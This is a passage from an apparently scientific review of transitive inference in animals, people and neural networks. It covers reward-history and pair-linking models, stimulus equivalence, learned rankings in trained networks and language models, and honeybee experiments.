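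Updating only the winners also makes the gaps shrink towards the top, from 0.11 between G and H to 0.05 between A and B. People who learn this way should confuse high-ranking pictures more than low-ranking ones, and participants in the neighbours-only experiments did, especially early on. Models with unequal updating fitted their choices better than models with equal updating. Of the 128 participants, 64 updated almost only the winners and 15 almost only the losers. When people had feedback on every pair, models with equal updating fitted best. People therefore tended to use the kind of updating that works best in each setting.

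The best model outperformed both value transfer theory and RL-Elo, the chess-rating model. Much of its lead disappeared when the team added unequal updating and a memory for trained pairs to those two models. The three then scored 568, 573 and 576 on a measure of fit where lower is better. The results therefore support this family of models more strongly than they support the exact form of the equations.

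In two of the three neighbours-only experiments, the best model combined item values with a separate memory for trained pairs, which accounts for people's extra accuracy on neighbours. Letting the model link those memories to solve new pairs made the fit worse, which is evidence against the pair-linking account for this task. The evidence against a stored order is weaker, and Ciranka and colleagues allow that people may also build a map of the series. In their model, a picture's value depends on the strength of its opponents as well as on its own wins and losses, so "its own history of reward" describes that value only loosely.

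### Objections and replies

The squirrel monkeys' errors with three tins are hard to explain if each item has a single strength. Bryson and Leong argue that models which learn a single ranking learn it too well to make such errors. They build on an earlier model in which the animal works through a list of rules, such as "if A is present, take it" or "if E is present, avoid it". Avoiding E gives the right answer when there are two tins, but with three it leaves a random choice between the other two. Over all sets of three, an animal following these rules would take the highest tin 75% of the time and the middle one 25%, close to the monkeys' actual choices. Bryson and Leong show that reward can train such rules if the animal learns one weight for how much attention each item deserves and another for whether to take or avoid it. Reward history would still explain the behaviour, but without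 a single value for each item. Vasconcelos objects that this model needs further assumptions to produce a distance effect.

Bond and colleagues raise a different objection, that species differ in how far they depart from simple reward learning. They measured how much better each of 21 birds did on the trained pairs than their simulation. Species that live in large groups or depend on hidden stores of food outperformed the simulation by more, which they take as a sign that these birds remember relations between items. But the simulation is very simple, and a model with value transfer or configural values would also outperform it, so the result doesn't show that the more accurate birds used a stored order.

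The reward models also have several adjustable settings, and Zentall acknowledges that they fit the data well only when the right settings are chosen. Vasconcelos defends the models on the grounds that they predict exact percentages, whereas the ordering models of the time predicted only which pairs would be easier. Exact predictions are easier to refute, and Vasconcelos concedes that experiments that set reward against rank have refuted some of them.

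Vasconcelos questions the need for a mental line if reward history already explains the choices. This objection was stronger in 2008, when ordering models rarely specified how the line forms, than it has been since betasort appeared. The reward models have also become more complex, since Wynne's final version needs two kinds of value and three fitted parameters.

Human studies offer the account some support. Greene and colleagues trained people on a wordless five-item task without telling them that the items had an order. The participants preferred B to D, and their performance was unrelated to whether they had noticed the order. Frank and colleagues gave people midazolam, a drug thought to disrupt the hippocampus. It impaired their recall of words but improved their transitive choices. This result counts against concluding from Dusek and Eichenbaum's rats that transitive choice requires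 the hippocampus.

Vasconcelos is less confident about animals in the wild. A wild group contains far more pairs than a five-item series, its ranks can change, and laboratory animals struggle to learn even four pairs from reward. Vasconcelos suggests that wild animals may instead judge a rival by some sign of its fitness, in which case they would not need to infer its rank from other encounters.

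## The view that separate pairs are linked when a choice is made

In the pair-linking account, the learner remembers only the trained pairs, not positions or strengths. When B and D appear together, it has to work out the answer from those memories.

### The procedure and its errors

Such a learner could handle an unfamiliar pair as follows:

1. Start with one of the two items, say B, and recall a trained pair in which it wins (B over C).
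2. If the loser of that pair is the other item on offer, choose the item you started with.
3. If not, recall a pair in which that loser wins (C over D), and return to step 2.
4. If the chain runs out, start again from the other item. Starting from D, for instance, leads to E and no further.
5. If a memory fails at any point, guess.

Suppose each recall succeeds nine times in ten. A pair at symbolic distance d needs d successful recalls in a row, which happens with probability 0.9^d, and a guess is right half the time. Accuracy is therefore

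P(correct) = 0.9^d + ½(1 − 0.9^d).

The times in the table assume that each recall takes 0.2 seconds and that the learner starts from the right item.

| Symbolic distance | Chance that every recall succeeds | Accuracy | Time spent recalling |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.90 | 0.95 | 0.2 s |
| 2 | 0.81 | 0.91 | 0.4 s |
| 3 | 0.73 | 0.86 | 0.6 s |
| 4 | 0.66 | 0.83 | 0.8 s |

Accuracy falls and response time rises as distance increases. People and language models sometimes show this reversed distance effect, but animals usually show the opposite.

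The procedure also violates strong stochastic transitivity, because the learner chooses A over B and B over C 95% of the time each, but A over C only 91% of the time. The learner still chooses the higher item more often in every pair, so a researcher who looked only at the majority choice would see a perfect ranking.

If the learner forgot that C ranks above D, nothing would connect A, B and C to D and E, so it would have to guess on all six pairs that cross the gap. A habit of choosing A and avoiding E would still give the correct answer on four of them, leaving only BD and CD at chance.

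McGonigle and Chalmers proposed a simpler version in 1977, which Colombo and Scarf describe. An animal that sees B and D is equally likely to treat them as the pair BC, the pair CD or an unknown pair. It takes B if it treats them as BC, avoids D if it treats them as CD, and otherwise guesses. It therefore chooses B (1 + 1 + ½)/3 of the time, or 83%, which is close to what many animals do. But B also appears in AB, where it loses, and D appears in DE, where it wins. If the animal recalled those pairs just as often, they would cancel B's advantage, so the model is incomplete without a reason for the animal to favour the two pairs that contain C.

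### How separate memories can imitate an order

*Generalization Through the Recurrent Interaction of Episodic Memories* (Kumaran and McClelland, 2012) presents a model called REMERGE, which links separate pairs when a choice is made. The model represents the hippocampus as a store of separate memories, with one unit for each trained pair. Other units represent single items, and activity flows in both directions between the item units and the pair units. The unit for the pair BC also favours choosing B and discourages choosing C.

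When B and D appear, the model settles on a choice in this way:

1. B and D activate the units for AB, BC, CD and DE equally, since each of these pairs contains one of the two items.
2. The pair units send activity back to the items. C receives it from both BC and CD, while A and E each receive it from only one pair.
3. C, now more active than A or E, strengthens BC and CD at the expense of AB and DE.
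4. BC and CD together favour B.

The model handles longer gaps in the same way. If B appears with E in a six-item series, the BC unit activates C and the DE unit activates D. C and D then activate the CD unit, although neither item is on the screen. The model picks the higher item without storing any item's rank, so its choices can look like those of a learner that represents the items in order along a line.

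Linking can also avoid lower accuracy on pairs that are farther apart in the order if the memories act together rather than one after another. Kumaran and McClelland simulated an experiment by Ryan and colleagues in which 20 adults learned a series of six abstract pictures. The adults did about as well on BE as on BD and CE, and the simulation showed the same general pattern. Similar accuracy across distances is therefore evidence against the step-by-step procedure, but not against every form of linking.

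REMERGE predicts that success on untrained pairs will lag behind success on trained ones. Weak pair memories can be enough to choose B over C but too weak to give C the extra activity that decides between B and D. As the memories strengthen, correct choices on untrained pairs emerge without further learning about the series. Ryan's participants fit this prediction, since they improved on both kinds of pair together and were slightly worse on the untrained ones. Jensen and colleagues' macaques do not fit it, because they chose correctly on untrained interior pairs while still close to chance on the trained interior pairs.

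The clearest evidence that people can link memories comes from a task with no order in it. Kumaran and McClelland describe an experiment by Zeithamova and Preston in which 23 people saw pairs of objects once each, such as A with B and B with C, and then had to say whether C or Z went with A. They could not rely on a ranking or a history of reward, because both objects were equally familiar and neither had ever been a wrong answer. The participants scored 82% on pairs they had seen and 64% on the indirect ones. Allowing for guesses, 82% correct means that they recalled a pair about 64% of the time. If they recalled all pairs equally well, they would recall both pairs needed for an indirect choice 41% of the time and, guessing otherwise, score 70%, a little above the actual 64%.

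In four experiments with a similar task, *Retrieval-Based Model Accounts for Striking Profile of Episodic Memory and Generalization* found that better memory for the separate episodes went with better inference. Linking at the moment of choice predicts this result. However, people might instead join A, B and C into one memory as they study them, in which case careful study would improve both scores. *Hippocampal and medial prefrontal cortices encode structural task representations* (2022) describes the debate between these two explanations as unsettled after decades.

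A learner may begin by linking separate pairs when it makes a choice and later form a stored shortcut. *Memory reactivation during rest forms shortcuts in a cognitive map* reports that, in mice, hippocampal activity represented B, the item linking A and C, when the animal had to choose. During rest, the activity increasingly went from A to C without B.

### Links that weaken along a chain

Research on stimulus equivalence uses longer chains. Participants learn to match arbitrary symbols, A with B, B with C, C with D and so on, and then must match symbols that never appeared together in training. A node is a symbol that training has linked to at least two others, and nodal distance is the number of nodes between two symbols, so A and C are one node apart and A and D are two. The symbols belong to one group and have no ranks, so a wide gap on an internal scale can't make distant pairs easier.

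Tovar and Westermann (2017), in *A Neurocomputational Approach to Trained and Transitive Relations in Equivalence Classes*, review studies in which people matched untrained pairs more slowly and less accurately than trained ones, and in which the relation between two symbols weakened as the number of nodes between them grew. Amd, Machado and colleagues (2019), in *Effects of Nodal Distance on Conditioned Stimulus Valences Across Time*, explain that a meaningless symbol takes on emotional value when it repeatedly appears with emotional faces, and that other symbols can acquire this value through their links with the first. This effect can also weaken with each additional node. A preference acquired this way would depend on how many nodes separate an option from the original source of value, even if the person had no ranking of the options.

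Researchers have disputed whether having more nodes itself makes responses slower and less accurate, since training on a chain can give some relations more practice than others. Imam (2006), in *Experimental control of nodality via equal presentations of conditional discriminations*, equalised the presentations and found that neither speed nor accuracy fell as nodes increased. Wang, Dack and colleagues (2011), in *Preserved nodal number effects under equal reinforcement*, equalised reinforcement and found an effect on response speed, though in their first experiment it appeared when participants had no time limit. The effect probably exists, but it depends on the test conditions.

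Response times also fit the step-by-step procedure poorly in at least one study. *Maintained Nodal-Distance Effects in Equivalence Classes* (1995) taught two people to press a key a certain number of times for the symbols at the ends of each chain, then tested them on the symbols in between. They became less likely to respond appropriately as nodal distance increased, but they were slowest at intermediate distances. Someone who recalled one link after another should have been slowest at the greatest distance.

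Even a perfectly regular effect of nodal distance would not show that people link pairs when they choose, because Tovar and Westermann's model reproduces nodal distance effects although much of its linking takes place during training. In the model, each symbol has one unit, and two units that are active together develop a stronger connection. Once the model has learned A with B and B with C, activity spreads from A through B to C. A and C are then active together, so a direct connection forms between them, although they have never appeared together. These untrained connections are weaker between more distant symbols.

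### Pigeons and monkeys that learn sequences

Comparisons of pigeons and monkeys once seemed to show that some animals learn a chain while others learn an order. In the simultaneous chaining task, which Terrace (2010) reviews in *The Comparative Psychology of Serially Organized Behavior*, all the items appear on the screen at once and change places on every trial. The animal has to touch them in a fixed sequence, such as A, B, C, D, E. It gets food only after completing the sequence, and any mistake ends the trial.

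After the animals had learned the sequence, researchers showed them two items at a time. In a simple chain, touching A is the cue for touching B, and touching B is the cue for touching C. If only B and D are on the screen, the animal has no cue to start from because it has not just touched A. It should therefore guess on any pair without A.

Terrace's ten pigeons completed the five-item sequence on more than 75% of trials but were at chance on BC, BD and CD. They did well on the other seven pairs, all of which contain A or E. Terrace concluded that they had learned to touch A first, E last and anything else by default. Four monkeys trained by D'Amato and Colombo did well on all ten pairs.

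The monkeys also took longer to touch the first item of a pair when it came later in the sequence, and longer to touch the second when more items fell between the two in the sequence. Pigeons showed neither pattern. Terrace and others took this timing as evidence that the monkeys remembered the whole list and scanned it from the beginning.

The monkeys had evidently learned more than a chain of touches, but their response times don't show whether they had stored the items as a line or linked separate pairs. An animal that recalls one pair after another needs one step to get from B to C and two to get from B to D, so it too should be slower when the items in between are missing.

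A later experiment is harder to reconcile with linking. Monkeys that had learned four seven-item lists saw pairs from one list or from two. Accuracy was close to 100% in the first session, and responses became more accurate and faster as the difference in position grew. Terrace notes that an account based on the number of associative steps predicts the reverse. The monkeys did equally well on pairs from different lists, even though no chain of associations connected those items. However, they had learned 22 lists in all by then, and monkeys with less practice may rely on other methods.

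The pigeons' failure depended on the test. Colombo and Scarf suspected that the sudden change from a full sequence to a mixture of pairs had confused the birds, so they retested pigeons with a single pair, either BC or BD. Birds that had to touch the pair in its original order learned much faster than birds that had to reverse it. In a second experiment, four pigeons did well on 16 BC trials scattered among ordinary four-item trials. Success on BC requires only a memory of two neighbours. The BD result is more informative, but it comes from two birds in each condition.

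Meier, Sepehri and Kelly (2021), in *Age affects pigeons' (Columba livia) memory capacity*, had pigeons walk to coloured feeders in sequence. Four birds trained on four feeders later chose between two at a time. They chose the second over the fourth on every trial, but the second over the third only 46% of the time and the third over the fourth 58% of the time. If they had chosen between the second and fourth by linking those neighbouring pairs, they should have been close to chance. Meier and colleagues suggest that the pigeons had a rough sense of which feeders came earlier or later. However, each bird had at most three trials per pair. The birds had also trained on the second feeder much longer than on the fourth, so they may simply have preferred the one they had practised more.

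### Written reasoning as a chain of links

Language models can link pairs in writing. A model asked whether B ranks above D can first write that B ranks above C and C ranks above D, and each line it writes becomes part of the input for the next. Researchers call this intermediate text a reasoning trace.

Tong, Çakar and Pehlevan (2026), in *Boule or Baguette?*, studied when such traces help. In one experiment, they arranged symbols in separate branches, each a single line, and had a small network judge whether one symbol led to another. They trained it on pairs up to a certain distance apart and tested it on more distant ones. One version of the network answered immediately, while the other first listed all the symbols in the second symbol's branch.

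As the number of branches grew, the accuracy of direct answers on the more distant pairs fell roughly with the square of that number, while accuracy with traces stayed high. Longer branches were a greater problem for the network that wrote traces, because a longer list makes it harder to pick out the one symbol that determines the answer. To learn branches twice as long, that network needed about four times as many units in each layer, while the direct network needed about twice as many.

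Unlike the numbered procedure, this trace covers the whole branch, however close the two symbols are. A shorter trace that stopped at the first symbol generalised much worse. The task also did not require ranking. Whenever the correct answer was no, the two symbols came from different branches, so the network only had to tell whether they shared a branch. That makes the task closer to a test of stimulus equivalence than to choosing between B and D.

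Tong and colleagues found a similar trade-off in much larger language models, using 23 million logical statements with computer-checkable proofs. They trained some models to write a proof before answering true or false and others to answer directly, then tested both on statements with longer proofs. Writing the proof generally helped on sets with many different statements and fairly short proofs. It hurt on narrower sets, including the one with the longest proofs, where direct answers from a seven-billion-parameter model were up to 50 percentage points more accurate.

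In the simple arithmetic of linking, a broken chain leads to a guess, but on the long problems the models often kept writing and never reached an answer. Otherwise, traces tended to reduce wrong answers. These models learned from proofs that the researchers supplied. Many current reasoning models instead develop their own traces through reinforcement learning, so the point at which longer chains become harmful may differ.

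A written chain is also imperfect evidence of how a model reached its answer, because Tong and colleagues found that correct answers sometimes followed invalid proofs. Suppose a model writes out a chain of preferences and then chooses honesty over saving money. Researchers could ask it to make the same choice without writing any steps. If it still chose honesty, it did not need the written chain, although it might have linked the same preferences internally.

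## The view that ordinary training produces a ranking by itself

The small network that De Lillo and colleagues trained to correct its errors preferred B to D, although nobody had built an ordering into it. Lippl, Kay and colleagues (2024) explain why in *A mathematical theory of relational generalization in transitive inference*. They show mathematically that many ordinary learning systems rank the items after training on neighbouring pairs alone. One is gradient descent, the standard way to train a neural network, which adjusts the parameters in small steps that reduce error. Greg Jensen and Vincent Ferrera, who coauthored the paper, had earlier developed betasort, which is designed to build an ordering.

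### A score for each item and a memory for each pair

The network receives two items side by side and produces one number, which is positive if it picks the first item and negative if it picks the second. The training target is +1 when the first item ranks higher and −1 when it ranks lower. Every pair appears in both orders, so an item has equal and opposite effects on the output in first and second place.

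If the network can only add one contribution from each item, its output for B and D is r(B) − r(D), where r is the score each item acquires in training. As in the item-value account, scores that order every trained pair correctly also order every untrained pair correctly.

Most networks have more freedom, because they mix their inputs. Some of their internal units respond to B and C together in a way that isn't the sum of a response to B and a response to C. Cheng and Lippl (2026), in *A mathematical theory of balancing relational generalization and memorization*, show that the output then has two parts:

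output(X, Y) = r(X) − r(Y) + t(X, Y).

The term t(X, Y) is a memory for that pair, much like the configural values in Wynne's final model. The memory for B with D starts at zero, and no training trial changes it, so the output for B and D is still r(B) − r(D). Lippl and Stachenfeld (2024), in *When does compositional structure yield compositional generalization?*, prove a more general version of this result, in which the network responds to a new combination by adding values for the parts that appeared in training.

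A network could answer all the trained pairs from pair memories alone, leaving every item score at zero. Training does not produce this solution because gradient descent that starts from zero reaches the solution with the smallest sum of squared weights. Splitting an answer across weights makes that sum smaller. One weight of 1 adds 1 to the sum, while two weights of ½ add only ½ in total. The network therefore puts part of each trained answer into the item scores, and this part carries over to new pairs.

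The proof assumes that the network's features are fixed, meaning that an unchanging layer converts each pair into a long list of numbers and training adjusts only the weights that combine them. Theorists call this a kernel model, and it approximates very wide networks well. The proof also assumes that all the items are equally similar to one another, which is reasonable for arbitrary pictures but not for values, since honesty and candour have more in common than either has with saving money.

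### From a pure ranking to a lookup table

The conjunctivity factor, α, measures how strongly the features represent particular pairs rather than single items. It depends on how similar the features of two trials are:

α = 1 − 2(κₒ − κ_d) / (κₛ − κ_d).

Here κₛ is the similarity of a trial to itself, κₒ the similarity of two trials that share one item in the same place (AB and AC), and κ_d the similarity of two trials that share none. A network with one unit for each item in each place has similarities of 2, 1 and 0, so α is 0. A network with one unit for each pair has similarities of 1, 0 and 0, so α is 1. A network with both sets of units has similarities of 3, 1 and 0, so α is one third. Cheng and Lippl give α as about 0.15 for a typical network with one hidden layer.

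Their formula gives the following values for five items when the network fits the trained pairs exactly.

| α | Score of A | Score of B | Output for B and C (trained) | Output for B and D (untrained) | Output for A and E (untrained) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 2.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 2.00 | 4.00 |
| 0.15 | 1.08 | 0.46 | 1.00 | 0.92 | 2.16 |
| 0.5 | 0.36 | 0.09 | 1.00 | 0.18 | 0.73 |
| 0.9 | 0.05 | 0.003 | 1.00 | 0.005 | 0.11 |
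| 1 | 0 | 0 | 1.00 | 0 | 0 |

At 0 the network relies entirely on a ranking of the items, and at 1 it is a lookup table that gives no preference on a new pair. At every value in between, it picks B over D. However, the theory guarantees only the sign of the output, and at 0.9 the preference for B is so weak that a little noise would hide it.

The table is also consistent with two findings that seemed to conflict. Jensen and colleagues' macaques chose correctly on untrained interior pairs but were close to chance on the trained ones. This makes sense if α is near 0, because the output for B and D is then twice the output for B and C. The people in Ciranka and colleagues' study did better on neighbouring pairs than their item values predicted. A small amount of pair memory would have that effect, and at α = 0.15 the output for the trained pair is already slightly larger.

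The theory does not guarantee a low α. Lippl and Stachenfeld prove that in a common type of network with fixed random weights, α approaches 1 as the network gets deeper. They also trained image-recognition networks to add hidden values assigned to two pictures. For new combinations, the outputs were roughly proportional to the correct sums but too small, much as the scores in the table shrink when pair memories account for part of what is learned.

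### Five items by hand

The scores for five items are easy to derive, and the derivation shows when an end effect should appear.

Suppose training requires each item to score at least 1 more than the item below it, and otherwise minimizes the sum of squared scores. The solution for five items is 2, 1, 0, −1, −2, with a sum of squares of 10. Widening the gap between A and B to 1.5 raises the sum to 12.2, even after re-centring the scores on zero, and narrowing any gap breaks the requirement. The items are therefore equally spaced, and there is no end effect.

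Now suppose that training can miss its targets at a cost. Call the scores a to e, and minimise

(a − b − 1)² + (b − c − 1)² + (c − d − 1)² + (d − e − 1)² + 0.1(a² + b² + c² + d² + e²).

By symmetry, c is 0, d is −b and e is −a. Setting the slopes with respect to a and b to zero gives

- 1.1a − b = 1
- 2.1b = a

so b = 1/1.31 = 0.76 and a = 1.60. The scores are 1.60, 0.76, 0, −0.76 and −1.60. The outer gaps are 0.84 and the inner ones 0.76, which is a mild end effect.

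The inner gaps are narrower because narrowing them brings more items closer to zero. Narrowing the gap between B and C moves both A and B toward zero, while narrowing the gap between A and B moves only A. The gap between A and B falls short of its target by 0.1 × 1.60, or 0.16, and the gap between B and C by 0.1 × (1.60 + 0.76), or 0.24.

The same equations describe a network that fits every trained pair exactly, with an α of about 0.05 and pair memories making up the shortfalls. In general, the 0.1 becomes 2α/(1 − α), so a network with more pair memory has a larger relative difference between its outer and inner gaps.

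This calculation bears on the explanation of the end effect in Singh (2026), *Emergent Ordinal Geometry in Transformers Trained on Local Comparisons*. Singh proves that the smallest solution with a required minimum gap is equally spaced, then attributes the end effect to the same preference for small weights, arguing that an end item has only one neighbour and so can drift outwards with little added penalty. But end items also have only one neighbour in the proof, and the spacing is still equal. Singh replies that the proof assumes every item faces the same number of constraints, yet no step of the proof uses that assumption. Moving an end item outwards also adds more to the penalty than moving any other item outwards by the same amount, because the penalty grows with the square of the score.

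A preference for small weights can still help to explain the end effect if training also tolerates misses, as it did for Singh's networks. Their training objective set no fixed target for each gap and rewarded widening it less and less, while weight decay, which steadily shrinks the parameters, counteracted the widening. This combination favours wider outer gaps for the reason just given.

The order of learning can also produce an end effect with no penalty on large scores. *The inherent capacity of neurons to learn order relations* (Yang and Maass, 2026) models a single neuron whose output is an item's score. If the higher item's score in a pair does not exceed the lower item's by at least 1, the rule raises the higher item's score by 0.1 and lowers the other by 0.1. After one trial with each of the four pairs in a five-item series, A is at 0.1 and E at −0.1, while B, C and D have each moved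 up once and down once and are back at 0. End items only move outwards, while the changes to middle items partly cancel. With ten items, the neuron learned the whole order after about 94 corrections on average, and the gaps between scores were widest at the ends.

Yang and Maass's rule also worked when the codes for different items overlapped slightly. In *Transitive reasoning as linear classification*, Ferrera, Lippl and colleagues (2026) obtain a ranking with an even simpler method, least-squares fitting, which is commonly used to draw a trend line through data. It produces correct choices on new pairs and a distance effect without assuming that the items have an order.

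### When training changes the features

In most neural networks, training changes the features as well as the weights that combine them. Lippl and colleagues found that networks whose features change a great deal generalise poorly on transitive inference and behave unlike animals. This was unexpected, because changing features improves generalisation on many other tasks. Training still favours small weights, but in these networks that also applies to the weights that build the features. The solution with the smallest weights overall then encodes the trained relations locally, without placing the items in a single transitive ranking.

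*Emergent neural dynamics and geometry for generalization in a transitive inference task* (2024) describes trained networks that did much better, getting every untrained pair right although they had no obvious transitive structure before training. The networks found several different solutions, and one intuitive kind did not match how people behaved on the same task. A network can therefore still produce a ranking when its features change, but the proof for fixed features no longer guarantees it.

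Singh's experiments show how fragile the ranking can be. Singh trained small transformers, the type of network behind modern language models, on neighbouring pairs from hidden orders of 10, 15 and 20 items. Each network had one layer and roughly 50,000 parameters. The networks learned the trained pairs almost at once but took longer to get the untrained pairs right. As their accuracy on those pairs rose, their internal codes for the items settled close to a line. With 15 items, position along that line correlated at 0.96 with true rank, and the networks were more confident about items further apart.

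With continued training, accuracy on untrained pairs declined and the line broke up. Without weight decay the line never formed, and Singh tuned the weight decay separately for each length of series. The reported results come from the moment when accuracy on untrained pairs peaked, so they show the networks at their best. In these networks the ranking was only a stage of training, so it is a less dependable default than the theory for fixed features suggests. It may be even less dependable when a transformer has to take the pairs from its context, where Geerts and colleagues found that generalisation can fail.

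Singh also looked for orderings in Qwen2.5-1.5B, a language model with 1.5 billion parameters, without training it further. The items were the digits, the months and a set of size words from "tiny" to "gigantic". For the digits, position along one of the main directions in the model's activity correlated with rank at about 0.81, compared with 0.41 for the months. Singh suggests that the correlation is lower for the months because they form a cycle, which doesn't fit on a line.

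The probes for digits, months and sizes pointed in nearly unrelated directions, so Singh concludes that the model has a separate axis for each domain and no general direction for "more". This is plausible, but the evidence is thin. In a space with so many dimensions, two poorly estimated directions will usually also look unrelated, and the digit probe was so noisy that in some layers it did worse than guessing the average rank. Singh did not test the directions by steering the model.

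### One exception to the order

Many real orders have exceptions. In poker, one starting hand can be favoured over a second, the second over a third, and the third over the first. Cheng and Lippl studied how a single exception affects a learned ranking. In their main example, a network learns the neighbouring pairs of nine items, A to I, and also learns to choose F over D. This creates a loop, since D beats E, E beats F and F beats D. The items before the loop (A to C) and after it (G to I) are still in order, so the network should choose C over G.

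The formula gives these scores when training puts no explicit penalty on large weights.

| α | A | B | C | D | E | F | G | H | I |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 3 | 2 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 | −1 | −2 | −3 |
| 0.15 | 1.15 | 0.55 | 0.15 | −0.19 | 0 | 0.19 | −0.15 | −0.55 | −1.15 |
| 0.5 | 0.36 | 0.09 | −0.02 | −0.17 | 0 | 0.17 | 0.02 | −0.09 | −0.36 |

With an α of 0, the network gives the three items in the loop the same score and can't learn any of the choices among them. With the other two values, it learns all nine trained pairs because pair memories correct errors in the scores. But the scores inside the loop are in reverse order, with F above D. Training favors small scores, so it pulls the items before the loop down towards zero and the items after it up towards zero.

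When α passes one third, C falls below G and the network reliably chooses wrongly between them. It still orders A, B and C correctly, and also G, H and I. Without an exception, this kind of network never misorders an untrained pair at any α below 1. Cheng and Lippl (2025) also found, in *A Mathematical Theory of Relational Generalization in the Face of Exceptions*, that α had to stay below about 0.3 in an earlier version with seven items and an exception between C and E.

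An explicit penalty on large weights, a common way to stop a network from memorising noise, weakens the pair memories and strengthens the pull towards zero. The network still gets the exception, F over D, right, but starts to get D against E and E against F wrong. A stronger penalty can also make it rank G above C. Adding ordered items on either side of the loop harms choices across it more than lengthening the loop does.

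Cheng and Lippl then fine-tuned four language models from the Llama and Qwen families, each with one to four billion parameters, by training them further on new examples. The models learned to answer yes or no when asked whether one invented sports team would beat another. Other versions of the task used real baseball teams, or poker hands in their true or reversed order.

When the order had no exception, the models generally chose above chance on untrained pairs, and for the sports teams they showed both distance and end effects. With the exception, they still did well on pairs from the same side of the loop. On pairs that spanned the loop, some models did well and others were wrong more often than right. When only the final layer of a Qwen model was free to change, the results were consistent with the theory: a stronger penalty pushed accuracy between C and G below chance, and lowered accuracy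 between A and C but never below chance.

The theory could not explain every result. The models usually learned the true poker order better than the reversed one, presumably because their earlier training had included some information about poker. Fine-tuning only a small set of added parameters generalised less well, and changing this method's main setting did not have the effect the theory would suggest.

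A developer who trains priorities into a model and adds one exception to an otherwise consistent list might confirm that the model has learned the exception without noticing that it has also reversed its choice between two options the exception doesn't mention.

### How much a ranking proves

The learned-ranking account overlaps with two of the older accounts. Like the item-value account, it gives each item a single number, but that number depends on the whole set of comparisons. For example, B and D win equally often in training, but in the simplest solution B scores 1 and D scores −1. Like the ordering account, it places the items on one scale, but the learner doesn't need to expect beforehand that they form a list.

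If ordinary training produces a ranking by itself, a ranking is weak evidence of any special mechanism. Suppose that 95% of learners with a dedicated ordering system would choose B over D, and that 90% of ordinary networks would too. A learner's choice of B then raises the odds that it has a dedicated system by only about 6%. The same reasoning applies to a language model whose choices fit a single set of scores. The fit may be real and useful for prediction, but a model could acquire such scores from many separate comparisons without having a mechanism that sets priorities.

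The failure to form a ranking is more informative, since it suggests strong pair memories or features that changed during training. Tasks that a ranking can't solve are informative too. Lippl and Stachenfeld show that networks with fixed features cannot generalise on matching tasks like those used to study stimulus equivalence. Suppose that A and C belong to one group and D and F to another, and that all four of the pairs below are new. The network can only add a value for the first item, p, to a value for the second, q. To judge all four pairs correctly it would need

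- p(A) + q(C) and p(D) + q(F) above zero, because these items match
- p(A) + q(F) and p(D) + q(C) below zero, because these do not.

But the first two sums and the last two add up to the same total, which cannot be both positive and negative. People can make such judgements, though imperfectly, as Zeithamova and Preston's participants did. They must use something more than scores learned over fixed features for that task, and they may use it for ordered series as well.

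## What a correct choice on an untrained pair shows

A preference for B over D does not by itself show that a learner has stored an ordering, because all four accounts can predict it. The table shows what different learners should do in a five-item series. It divides the item-value account into two cases, depending on whether B, C and D differ in strength after training. It also includes a learner that remembers each pair separately and never links them.

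| Learner | Premise pairs | Untrained pairs with an end item | B against D |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stored ordering | Correct | Correct | Correct |
| Item values, B stronger than D | Correct | Correct | Correct |
| Item values, B, C and D equal | AB and DE correct, BC and CD at chance | Correct | Chance |
| Linked pairs | Correct | Correct | Correct if memory for the pairs is good |
| Learned ranking | Correct | Correct | Correct, but weakly if pair memories do most of the work |
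| Separate pairs, plus a habit of taking A and avoiding E | Correct | Correct | Chance |

Pairs that include an end item do not distinguish between any of these learners. Choosing B over D is consistent with four of the six, so only failure on that pair cleanly rules anything out. A learner that picks B half the time over many trials is not choosing by a stored order, by unequal strengths or by linking pairs. Its choices on the premise pairs then help identify what it is doing, because a learner with separate memories gets BC and CD right, while one with equal strengths does not.

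A learner that fails the test might still succeed with different training. Bonin and Bshary (2023), in *In the absence of extensive initial training*, found that 19 cleaner wrasse, a reef fish, failed the five-item task. Hotta, Ueno and colleagues (2020), in *Transitive inference in cleaner wrasses (Labroides dimidiatus)*, had earlier reported success in four fish of the same species.

### Honeybees with fixed reward histories

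An animal that chooses freely rarely gets equal experience of B and D, even when the experimenter schedules them equally. Giurfa, Lee and Macri (2025), in *Honey bees rely on associative stimulus strength after training*, avoided this problem by removing choice from the training. They fixed honeybees in small tubes that left only the antennae and mouthparts free, and blew one odour at a time over them. A hungry bee extends its proboscis, or tongue, when sugar touches its antennae, and it soon does the same for an odour that comes just before sugar.

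For the higher odour in each pair, the sugar came two seconds after the odour. For the lower odour, the sugar came first, which teaches a bee not to expect more sugar. The bee's behaviour did not affect the trials, so B and D had the same number of each kind.

Five groups of 40 to 44 bees had 48 training trials each. Two groups learned the pairs in the order of the series, two began in the middle, and one had the pairs mixed in short blocks. The ranking was reversed for two groups, with E at the top. The team rotated the odours through the five ranks from bee to bee, so that a bee's natural preference for one odour could not be mistaken for a ranking.

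In the final test the bees smelled all five odours, one at a time and without sugar. They responded most to the odour that had always come before sugar and little to the one that never had. In all five groups they responded about equally to B and D. Responses to C fell where training had ended with C as the lower odour of a pair and rose where it had ended with C as the higher one.

Giurfa and colleagues conclude that the bees relied on the strength of each odour, with extra weight on recent trials. They found no sign of value transfer, which should have favoured the odour paired with the top one. They suggest that bees may be limited by their memory, because a foraging bee keeps to one kind of flower at a time and seldom needs several food memories at once.

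The first conclusion is well supported. The suggestion of a cognitive limit is less secure, because the bees no longer knew all the pairs by the end. In the four groups tested straight after each pair, the bees had learned it. But if they responded equally to B and D at the end, they can't still have been responding more to B than to C and more to C than to D. The training also gave them little information for building an order, even if they were able to build one, because they never smelled two odours together and only the timing of the trials indicated that A and B formed a pair.

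The experiment is more useful as a check on reported successes. Giurfa and colleagues describe an earlier study in which free-flying bees chose between patterns in a Y-shaped maze. The researchers divided each pattern's percentage of correct choices by its percentage of incorrect ones, and the ratio was always higher for B than for D. Those bees did not prefer B, but if they had, reward history could have explained it. Two species of paper wasp did prefer B in a task where the wrong colour gave an electric shock. Nobody had measured how long the wasps spent on each colour during training, so unequal experience may explain their choice.

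Other researchers now look at reward histories or collect further evidence before concluding that an animal has stored a series. *Mutations in neuroligin-3 in male mice impact behavioral flexibility* compares each mouse's rewarded and unrewarded choices of B and D over all of training. *Transitive reasoning in the adult domestic hen in a six-term series task* records response times and controls for alternative explanations before arguing that some hens had a mental representation of the series.

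### Transformers that copy the matching pair

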